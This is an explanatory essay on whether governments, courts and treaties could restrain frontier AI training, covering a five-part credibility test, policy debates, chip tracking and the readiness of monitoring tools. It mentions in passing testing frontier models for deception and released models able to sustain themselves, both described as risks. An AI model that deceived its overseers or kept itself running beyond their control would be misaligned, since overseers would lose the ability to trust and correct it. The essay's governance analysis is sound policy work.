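# Whether outside authorities can constrain advanced AI development

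## What outside intervention means and how to test a proposed mechanism

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether anyone outside these companies can restrain them.

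An outside authority is any actor beyond a developer's control that might constrain it, such as a government, regulator, court, foreign state or organised public. Restraint, in the strict sense, means slowing, steering or stopping the training of more capable models. It does not include limits on releasing or using existing models, although public argument often confuses the two. A mechanism of intervention is a causal chain that specifies who acts, what they know, what power they use, what it acts on and how anyone would verify the result. Without those details, no one can check some people's claim that no government would let a company build something truly dangerous, or others' claim that no government could prevent it.

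### How companies build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers, which takes less computing power ("compute") but a great deal of labour.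 Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests. The company deploys the system to its own staff or to customers, and keeps updating it after release. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The training run that produces a named model is the last step of a much larger research programme. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures depend on assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, but final runs took a minority of the spending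 at all three, despite their very different sizes.

Outsiders can try to control each input to AI development. Chips have drawn the most attention because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, large clusters are detectable, people can be denied access to hardware, its quantity is measurable, and few firms supply it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of those chips, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI. Compute thresholds and chip monitoring rely on these facts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds points of intervention further along: data centre inspections, protected channels for whistleblowers, outside evaluation of models, security for model weights, and bans on particular lines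 of research.

Authorities can intervene at some of these points for longer than at others. A government can refuse a shipment of chips next year as well as this year. But once a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, nobody can recall the weights.

### Who can act, and with what

Legislatures slowly create the duties and powers that most other authorities depend on. Agencies investigate, issue orders, and refuse or suspend permits. Courts award damages, grant injunctions and cancel agency orders. A foreign state may withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or close its market. Voters choose the legislators, and local residents can oppose a data centre. Governments can also apply pressure without any law behind it. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* describes governments that threaten regulation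 or withhold benefits until a company changes its models.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) compares how agencies and courts stop things, and treats the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as the clearest case of an agency acting fast. The US aviation regulator barred the aircraft on 13 March 2019, days after its second crash and before any finding of cause, and did not need a judge's permission. It was still the last of the main regulators to act, after China on 11 March and Europe on 12 March. Courts, by contrast, mostly act after an injury, and only when a claimant has the money and evidence to sue.

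Courts can also block an agency's precautionary halt, though a determined agency can reimpose it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked it because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge called this contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the first order.

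### Training, release and use

An authority may have power over one of the training, release or use of a model without having power over the other two. Power over training means control of chips, data centres and staff before the model exists. Power over release means control of who besides the developer gets access, whether through the company's servers or by downloading the weights. Power over use means control of what people do with a system once they have it.

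Existing AI law rarely restricts training. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, from statutes to corporate policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Those seven concern systems already running, services and their use, or presence on the market. For example, Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model. Promises to hold back development itself appear only in non-binding texts, such as developers' own safety frameworks. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 also concerned access to two finished models rather than training.

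A company barred from selling a model might still use it, perhaps to help build the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that make them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that rules triggered by "deployment" or by placing a product on the market may therefore miss these systems. How often they would depends on legal interpretation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined over 20 legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open in Europe. A regulator relying on the broad reading could not be sure of it until a court had ruled.

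Control over training has the opposite weakness. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from what happens when a model runs, such as sampling many answers, reasoning for longer, or working within software that lets it act as an agent. In his hypothetical example, a capability that requires 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more computing when the model is in use. Ansari also separates the developer from the company that deploys a model, the person who uses it and the person who trains it further, because a duty on one of them does not bind the rest. If a dangerous model already exists, containing it means restricting the hardware that could run it, which *The Closing Window* (2026) judges substantially harder than restricting training.

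Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating any developer whose yearly spending on AI research passes some level, rather than regulating particular models or uses. They argue that rules about models go out of date as techniques change, and that rules about uses burden the many firms that adopt AI. Denain and Wu's figures support this approach, since a rule about one model's final training run leaves most of the research computing untouched. But the proposal only determines which companies the law covers. Whether the law restrains them depends on what a regulator may order them to do, which the proposal leaves open.

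### When an intervention is credible

An intervention is credible if the authority is able and willing to carry it out, in time, at the cost it would bear. Perez's framework covers part of this. He asks of any power to stop a machine what it can stop, who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Those are questions about the design of a power, and a well-designed power may still go unused or arrive late. A test of credibility needs five questions:

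1. Knowledge: does the authority know what is happening?
2. Legal power: does the law allow it to act?
3. Dependence: does the power act on something the developer cannot do without?
4. Will: is the authority willing to pay the cost?
5. Time: can it act in time and keep the restriction in force?

A proposal fails if the answer to any of these questions is "no", however good the other answers are. In practice, though, most answers will be matters of degree. A measure that delays a developer by two months has failed as a ban but may still have had some value.

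An outside authority needs to know what developers are doing and how dangerous it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, and least about systems in internal use. Evidence of danger also takes time to gather. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

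Dependence is easy to overlook because an order can look severe but target the wrong thing. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the model, so the commission ordered it to delete both. Perez notes that the commission still relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Model weights can be copied quickly, and an outsider cannot easily confirm that every copy has been deleted.

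Officials may hold a power for years but lack the will to use it if they expect economic losses like those from the drilling moratorium. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast and a fall of about 71% in deepwater permits, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

Keeping a restriction in force depends partly on saying what would end it. The US regulator grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs and training that would remove the fault. Nobody has an equivalent list of repairs for an AI model that seems too dangerous to finish.

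### An invented case: halting one training run

Suppose a national regulator wants to halt a single training run. The developer has begun four months of pre-training on 100,000 chips, half in its own data centre and half in a rented one. The regulator fears that the finished model could carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

Satellite images can show a regulator where a data centre is, and electricity records can show that it is busy, but neither reveals whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers of an old one. The regulator has to learn that from the developer, the owner of the rented data centre, or an employee. Even a regulator that knows about the training cannot test the finished model for the abilities it fears, because that model does not exist yet. The evidence has to come from the previous model or from partly trained versions of the new one, and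 the developer holds both.

The regulator then needs a law to act under. In the United States it would have to use one from another field, since Perez found no AI-specific American instrument that gives a regulator the power to halt even a system already in operation. The developer would sue, and its lawyers would make the argument that worked against the drilling moratorium. They would say the regulator has shown that such models might be dangerous in general but has shown nothing about this particular model.

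Suppose the order survives and the chips are shut off, stopping the run within the hour. The developer still has its last saved copy of the weights and could resume on other chips, possibly abroad. It could also move its researchers to post-training the previous model. If the ratios that Denain and Wu found apply here, more than three quarters of its spending on research computing falls outside the order. The developer would also have a strong incentive to exploit the order's wording by claiming that its next project is a different run from the one it was told to stop. Apple tried something similar when a US court required it to permit links to outside payment pages. It permitted the links but charged a commission on the purchases, which the court held to be contempt.

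The halt is also expensive. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for an older type of chip, 100,000 idle chips cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a day. The developer pays this cost first and will try to recover it. The government may worry more about rival developers, at home and abroad, who carry on. It is quite possible that the regulator will support a halt but the ministers above it will not.

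An intervention can also come too late. If the regulator hears of the run after three weeks, spends six gathering evidence, and waits eight more because a judge has suspended its order, seventeen weeks have passed and the model is finished. Longer runs would give the regulator more time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but it also sees economic reasons for developers to avoid runs of more than about nine months. Once training ends, the dispute moves to release and use, where this regulator may have different powers or none.

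The statement that "the government will step in" gives no way of telling success from failure. It could refer to a statute, an emergency order, a public takeover of the company or a telephone call to its chief executive, and the five answers differ for each. A usable version would say, for example, that developers must notify the regulator thirty days before any large training run, that the regulator may refuse permission until an outside evaluator has tested the previous model, that data-centre owners must cut off any run without permission, and that inspectors visit every week. Every part of this can be doubted. Perhaps no legislature would pass it, or the inspectors could not tell training from ordinary use of a model. But evidence can bear on these doubts because each concerns a specific step.

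## Arguments about whether governments and the public will act in time

Most people who argue about restraining AI have no particular mechanism in mind and rely on general views about how officials respond to danger, how rival states behave and how long a new technology stays controllable. They disagree about all five conditions for a credible intervention, but most sharply about will and time.

### Whether officials will take the danger seriously

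People who feared AI long assumed that society would react too late. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone would know that it was time to act. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity and argued that events had begun to refute it. (He is not the Peter Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.)

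Barnett expected the rules on AI to grow stricter as AI grew more capable. When he wrote, AI had had little effect on the economy, yet President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain was hosting an international summit on the subject, and leading scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction. He argued that people plan ahead and often listen to experts, and that they would see capabilities improve over years rather than overnight. He also thought people would naturally care about not being killed by AI.

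Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as testing them in simulations or examining their inner workings. He worried more about bad regulation than about none. For example, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 passed with strong support from both parties, yet it made breaking a digital lock illegal even when no copyright infringement followed, and some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography. Barnett therefore favored expert work on the content of rules over public campaigning.

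One commenter replied that Barnett was counting on a good outcome too soon. The commenter argued that the declaration from the British summit was vague, and that a government could easily pass mostly sensible rules that left a huge gap for open-weight models. Barnett answered that his claim was about the trajectory of policy, and that early policies reflected how small AI's effects still were.

A more damaging objection was that campaigners had helped to bring about the policies Barnett cited. A forecast of strong regulation that assumes they keep campaigning cannot show that they could safely stop. Barnett said that forecasting a world without them would have little value, since they will almost certainly intervene. That is true, but it does not justify his advice, because the strong regulation may depend on their campaigning.

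Barnett predicted that officials would take AI steadily more seriously as it became more capable, but later events fit this only in part. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, recounts that President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 and sought to displace state AI laws that December. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models, under an order that expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Biden's order, Barnett's most prominent piece of evidence, had lasted less than fifteen months, and federal policy loosened while models improved. However, California and New York passed transparency laws in the meantime, and Barnett's forecast is for 2035, which is still years away.

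Even if concern did rise, MIRI doubts that it would lead to action. Its web page *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) reports that policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix the problem. These are impressions from meetings as of mid-2025, not survey results, but they show how each group could take the danger seriously and still leave it to the other. The page also cites Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but thought humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk grew.

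Government attention could also make things worse, because officials who grasp how powerful AI may become could decide that their country must win a race to build it. MIRI argues that nobody can win such a race unless someone first solves the technical problem of controlling the resulting AI. Koonin recommends that the United States treat leadership at the frontier as a policy objective in itself, so more government involvement could easily speed up development.

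### Whether holding back a technology is unusual

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described a double standard among researchers who feared AI. They would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious because it meant coordinating many people. Grace did not claim to know that slowing AI was right, but she thought a sensible first answer was "probably" and that people had rejected the idea without much thought.

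Grace's main evidence is that societies forgo valuable technologies all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country tries to clone people or alter their genes, even though countries have no explicit agreement against it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. She also thinks that economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

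She also thinks coordination does not require a world government. People everywhere avoid some actions because they would not benefit from them, and others because their neighbours would shame them. Applied to AI, this suggests many modest steps, such as researchers refusing certain projects, chip sellers choosing their customers, and companies agreeing in advance on the findings that would make them pause.

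Grace herself reports the main objection, from the blogger Scott Alexander, that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies and leave reckless developers in the lead. Other critics fear that if chips keep improving during a pause in training, the first models after the pause could be a sudden leap instead of a gradual advance, a problem known as an "overhang."

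Her examples also differ from AI in who has to act. The drug regulator could refuse a vaccine trial before it began, so restraint was the default. No comparable authority has to approve a large training run, so inaction favours the developer. Few of her cases involve an advantage that a rival army could use within a few years. The list is good evidence that some profitable technologies can be stopped, but weaker evidence that AI can be.

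### Whether rivals can hold back together

Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but he argues that three features of AI make attempts to regulate the development of more capable systems fail.

One is verification. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which inspectors can visit and count. Biological weapons are harder to find but leave some traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. In his view, AI leaves no traces, and outsiders can't tell a group training a model with 70 billion weights on rented machines from one forecasting the weather.

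He calls another the self-interest problem. He thinks the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements show that states keep agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and abandon them when it requires more. With AI, states would have a military motive to break an agreement as well as an economic one. Democracies would comply in public view, but closed states might not comply, so a treaty would bind the countries that worry him least.

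The remaining feature is AI's usefulness. Most states lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but restraint on AI would deprive doctors, farmers and programmers of something they want. Koonin doubts that any government could resist them for long.

He overstates his case on verification. A model with 70 billion parameters is small by frontier standards, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. A leading model still needs a large cluster of specialised chips, so inspectors could count the chips. But he is right that an observer cannot easily tell what a cluster is computing, and better training methods may reduce the number of chips needed.

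*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, addresses AI's usefulness by proposing to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Doctors would keep the tools they have but go without the better ones they expect, and Koonin's point about compounding benefits applies to those future tools.

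Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, rejects the premise about self-interest. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. He and Koonin could both be right, because a state's interest depends on how dangerous it believes the AI to be.

Some invented numbers show why. Two rival states each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth −10, and a draw is worth 0. If both hold back, each gains 6. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each state's result, and it is one and a half times as likely when both race as when only one does. The table gives the average result for the state that is choosing.

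| Belief about the chance that a lone racer causes catastrophe | Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Hold back | 6 | −10.9 |
| 1% | Race | 8.9 | −1.5 |
| 10% | Hold back | 6 | −19 |
| 10% | Race | −1 | −15 |

If the believed danger is 1%, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Koonin describes. At 10%, a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. This is an assurance game. With these numbers, the incentive to race against a rival that holds back disappears once the believed danger passes about 3.6%.

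So even if leaders were persuaded of the danger, as Miotti hopes, each state would still need to verify that the other had stopped. Koonin notes that another Hoover author, the historian Niall Ferguson, studied nuclear arms control and concluded that the United States and China should move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control.

### Whether only a universal law would work

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence against AI companies could not save anyone. His reasons also count against most ordinary policy. If one company closed, others would buy its chips. A national ban on large data centres would not protect a country's citizens from a superintelligence built in Iceland. He wrote that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay extinction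 rather than save 5% of humanity.

Yudkowsky therefore wants a law that applies everywhere. Governments would gather the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. MIRI distrusts government involvement but still demands it, because it thinks a universal law is necessary and that most of what governments do about AI brings such a law no closer.

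Grace had criticised this way of thinking more than three years earlier. She described a habit of treating an obstacle as worthless unless it stops every dangerous project, when real effects are a matter of degree. Even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, a delay has value if people can use the extra time to make AI safer or to negotiate his treaty. His comparison with 5% fewer deaths does not address whether they could.

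He also says much more about what the law should contain than about who would pass it. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a reply on the same forum, asks how anyone expects such a framework to come about without a political movement behind it.

To illustrate enforcement, Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He argues that the treaty's members should warn North Korea that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons, and that they should mean it. They should give this warning plainly and long in advance, because wars have started when one side misread the other's intentions. His possible examples are Hitler's reading of polite British warnings over Poland and Saddam Hussein's misunderstanding with American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait.

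Stating a threat plainly prevents misunderstanding but doesn't ensure that the other side believes it. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the modern theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained that a threat works only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out. Once the other side has defied the threat, carrying it out may be worse for the threatener than backing down, and both sides can see this beforehand. If bombing the data centre risks nuclear retaliation, North Korea may understand the warning and still build the centre.

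When carrying out a threat would hurt the government making it, that government can still make the threat more believable. It can commit itself in ways that are hard to undo, divide the punishment into smaller steps that it would readily take, or convince others that it fears the forbidden act more than the consequences of punishing it. Yudkowsky relies mainly on the last of these, so his treaty needs leaders who are sincerely terrified of superintelligence, and few have seemed to be. A minister who threatens to close a domestic developer may also struggle to be believed if the stock market and the armed forces have come to depend on it.

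Yudkowsky cites the effort against nuclear proliferation as a precedent, since it slowed the spread of the bomb without a global tyranny. But North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and exploded its first device in 2006, so the treaty did not stop a determined state, though it may have delayed one.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that even a government willing to control a technology faces a dilemma about when to act. Early on, the government can easily change the technology's course, but nobody yet knows what harm the technology will do. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harm is clear, firms, workers and customers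 have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Fast AI development makes the dilemma worse because it shortens the period in which a government has both some knowledge and some power. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers from the Institute for Law & AI, propose to get around this by having governments acquire knowledge and legal authority now and put off most restrictions until the need is clear. Their premise is that AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. They add that nobody knows what form the change will take, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that a competent agency takes years to build.

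Their programme includes reports from developers to a federal agency, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. The "radical" part is their proposal that governments spend an almost unlimited amount on this preparation, on the grounds that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost.

One argument against early restrictions is that governments predict technology badly. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock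 conclude that an agency should define which models are covered, because it can revise the definition faster than a legislature can.

The proposal would require little of companies. According to the essay, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. Bullock discussed the essay in *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The topics included whether the approach is too convenient for industry and whether governments have the political will for it.

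The proposal is weakest on political will. Reports and trained staff supply knowledge, and statutes supply legal power. But governments that act late also lack power in Collingridge's sense, because so many people have come to depend on the technology, and a well-staffed agency does not change that. By the time officials see a clear need to act, they will face richer companies and more dependent customers than they do today. Triggers written in advance would help by committing a government before acting becomes harder, though it would be difficult to get a legislature to agree on a binding one.

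Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should support capacity-building while they campaign for them, because neither a treaty against frontier development nor a moratorium on data centres has a realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. This is a good reason to build the capacity, but it gives no reason to expect that the need for it will become clear while there is still time to use it.

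### How the conditions combine

Suppose an intervention needs all five conditions from the test of credibility (knowledge, legal power, dependence, will and time), and each has a 70% chance of being met. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If they are always met or missed together, the chance is 70%. That is the maximum, because meeting all five cannot be likelier than meeting any one of them. The chance could be as low as zero if the conditions work against each other, for example if officials find the will only when it is too late.

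Conditions can be correlated because they share a cause. One such cause could be a serious AI accident that stops short of catastrophe, which people in the field call a warning shot. Suppose the chance of a warning shot is 50%, and each condition has a 95% chance of being met if it happens and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now about 40%, more than double what it would be if the conditions were independent. Nearly all of that 40% comes from cases in which the accident occurs.

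One accident could plausibly give officials evidence they lacked, make legislators readier to grant emergency powers, and make those powers less politically risky to use. It would do less to reduce dependence, since it would not change who makes the chips. It could also draw attention to the wrong problems. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model brought a brief period of attention, but that policymakers were still worrying about the wrong risks.

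People who multiply the probabilities of successive stages often forget that success at one stage is evidence about the next. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, but Trump won it. Surviving the first three stages should raise a candidate's estimated odds in the rest. Similarly, a government that has already passed a licensing law and hired inspectors is more likely than an average government to use them.

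The estimate also depends on how many conditions are listed. Splitting the five conditions into ten and still giving each 70% yields about 3%, though nothing in the world has changed. A chain of conditions also describes only one route. If three independent mechanisms each had a 17% chance, at least one would succeed about 42% of the time. In practice, all three would depend on the same government and voters, so the gain would be smaller.

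Optimists can make the opposite mistake by treating "humanity will rally" as a single condition and giving it perhaps a 70% chance, without noticing that it includes all five conditions.

The answer rose from 17% to 40% to 70% when only the assumptions about correlation changed. Reasoning cannot supply the missing facts about AI. Koonin and Yudkowsky, for instance, agree that no country can contain frontier AI by acting alone. Koonin concludes that comprehensive control is futile, and Yudkowsky that it must be global. Their conclusions differ largely because they disagree about an engineering question, whether anyone can keep track of the chips.

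## Technical studies of whether AI training could be restricted

Several groups have studied whether anyone could track the chips used to train AI. Much of the detailed work comes from MIRI, which wants to halt advanced AI development and so has a reason to conclude that a halt is possible. MIRI does say in its papers which of the tools don't exist yet.

### Why chips are the favoured lever

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the case for controlling chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and researchers can move abroad, but chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. MIRI researchers helped write the page, and its authors call it a first draft.

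The case that AI training could be restricted starts with how hard advanced chips are to make. ASML's most advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) puts the number of plants making chips of the 14-nanometre class or better at fewer than two dozen as of 2023. The MIRI group thinks even an advanced country would need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain, so a coalition that controlled it could count new chips as they left the factory.

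AI chips are also easy to tell apart from other chips. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost about $30,000 and was designed for data centres. It does AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary processor, so controls on such chips don't have to affect phones or laptops.

Finally, a developer needs many chips. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands, and each chip draws about as much power as an average American home. Such a site needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A state could build one inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but 200,000 chips would need about twenty tank trucks of fuel a day, according to the paper's rough calculation.

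This reasoning holds only while training a leading model takes roughly 100,000 chips, because a data centre with a few hundred would look like any other building.

### What a restraint regime would contain

Scher and colleagues turned the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps in the run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

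The ban would apply to training runs that use far less compute than companies already use. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and even DeepSeek's low-cost R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The ban would let people keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A group secretly using a cluster of that size could therefore do training that it should have declared, but it would struggle to complete a banned run.

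Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblower reports and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the data centres to check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones.

The most controversial part of Scher and colleagues' proposal is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the monitoring. Without the ban, developers could keep improving their models within the compute limit. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview. They also think such bans are normally a bad idea and want this one to be narrow.

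They insist on a worldwide agreement because smaller ones would not last. They estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, when it was written. They concede that there was no political will for the treaty, and that adopting it would mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead and risking exposing secrets to inspectors.

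Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler measure, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that factories had closed, without needing to know what any computer was calculating. Barnett and colleagues suggest that this alone might delay dangerous AI by decades. But the halt would leave existing chips in use, so the later it starts, the less useful it is. In 2025 they cited forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

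The same paper grades the technical readiness of each tool it considers. Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and verifying that a chip factory has closed all get the top grade, which means no technological obstacle remains. Controls built into chips get the lowest grade because they lack even working prototypes. Even where the technology is ready, China or the United States could refuse to let the other's inspectors into a military data centre.

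### How governments could lose the option

In June 2026 Peter Barnett of MIRI published *The Closing Window*, which examines whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. He takes a regime like the draft treaty as his model and lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make such a regime harder or impossible. He also rates how reversible each development is.

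| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including more computing when a model runs |
| Dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of models that can sustain themselves |
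| Politics | Company influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Everything in the last column involves knowledge or software. Governments can find smuggled chips and change their minds about inspections, but they cannot make people forget a better training method.

Barnett also charts which developments cause which others, and he lists a refusal of verification as a possible direct cause of both failed research limits and the development of a dangerous model. Political obstacles could therefore be more serious than they look in the table. Leaders could remove such an obstacle quickly, but it may do permanent harm if they leave it in place long enough. The table's ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he offers no measurements to support them.

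He considers it most important to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, because restricting its use afterwards would be much harder. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of that size.

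Ordering the developer to delete the model would not be enough either. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and the developer could keep one more easily than any thief could. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival state. Authorities would therefore have to watch every cluster able to run the model, including many that were previously too small to matter. Barnett thinks containment could be effectively impossible if someone had published the weights.

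Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, as any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or do either after modification. A government could easily allow such a model unknowingly, since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training or say how much help with research is too much. Barnett accepts that there are no clear points of no return and recommends acting early.

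That advice is hard to apply, because the same uncertainty would have justified acting in 2020 and will justify it next year. But the measures he asks for now are fairly modest, and none would require halting any training. He wants governments to trace chips, keep chipmaking equipment in few countries, require developers to report capabilities, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres.

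### Which monitoring tools exist

Policy papers often discuss chips that count their own operations or refuse to run without a licence as if they were already available. Ansari reviewed the proposals, sorted them into 20 mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. Some mechanisms appear at more than one stage of readiness because they have simple and ambitious versions.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
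| Usable now | Cloud billing records; electricity monitoring; physical inspection; export controls; cutting off cloud customers |
| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; a registry of chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

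Location checking is one of the more practical ideas. A server sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years.

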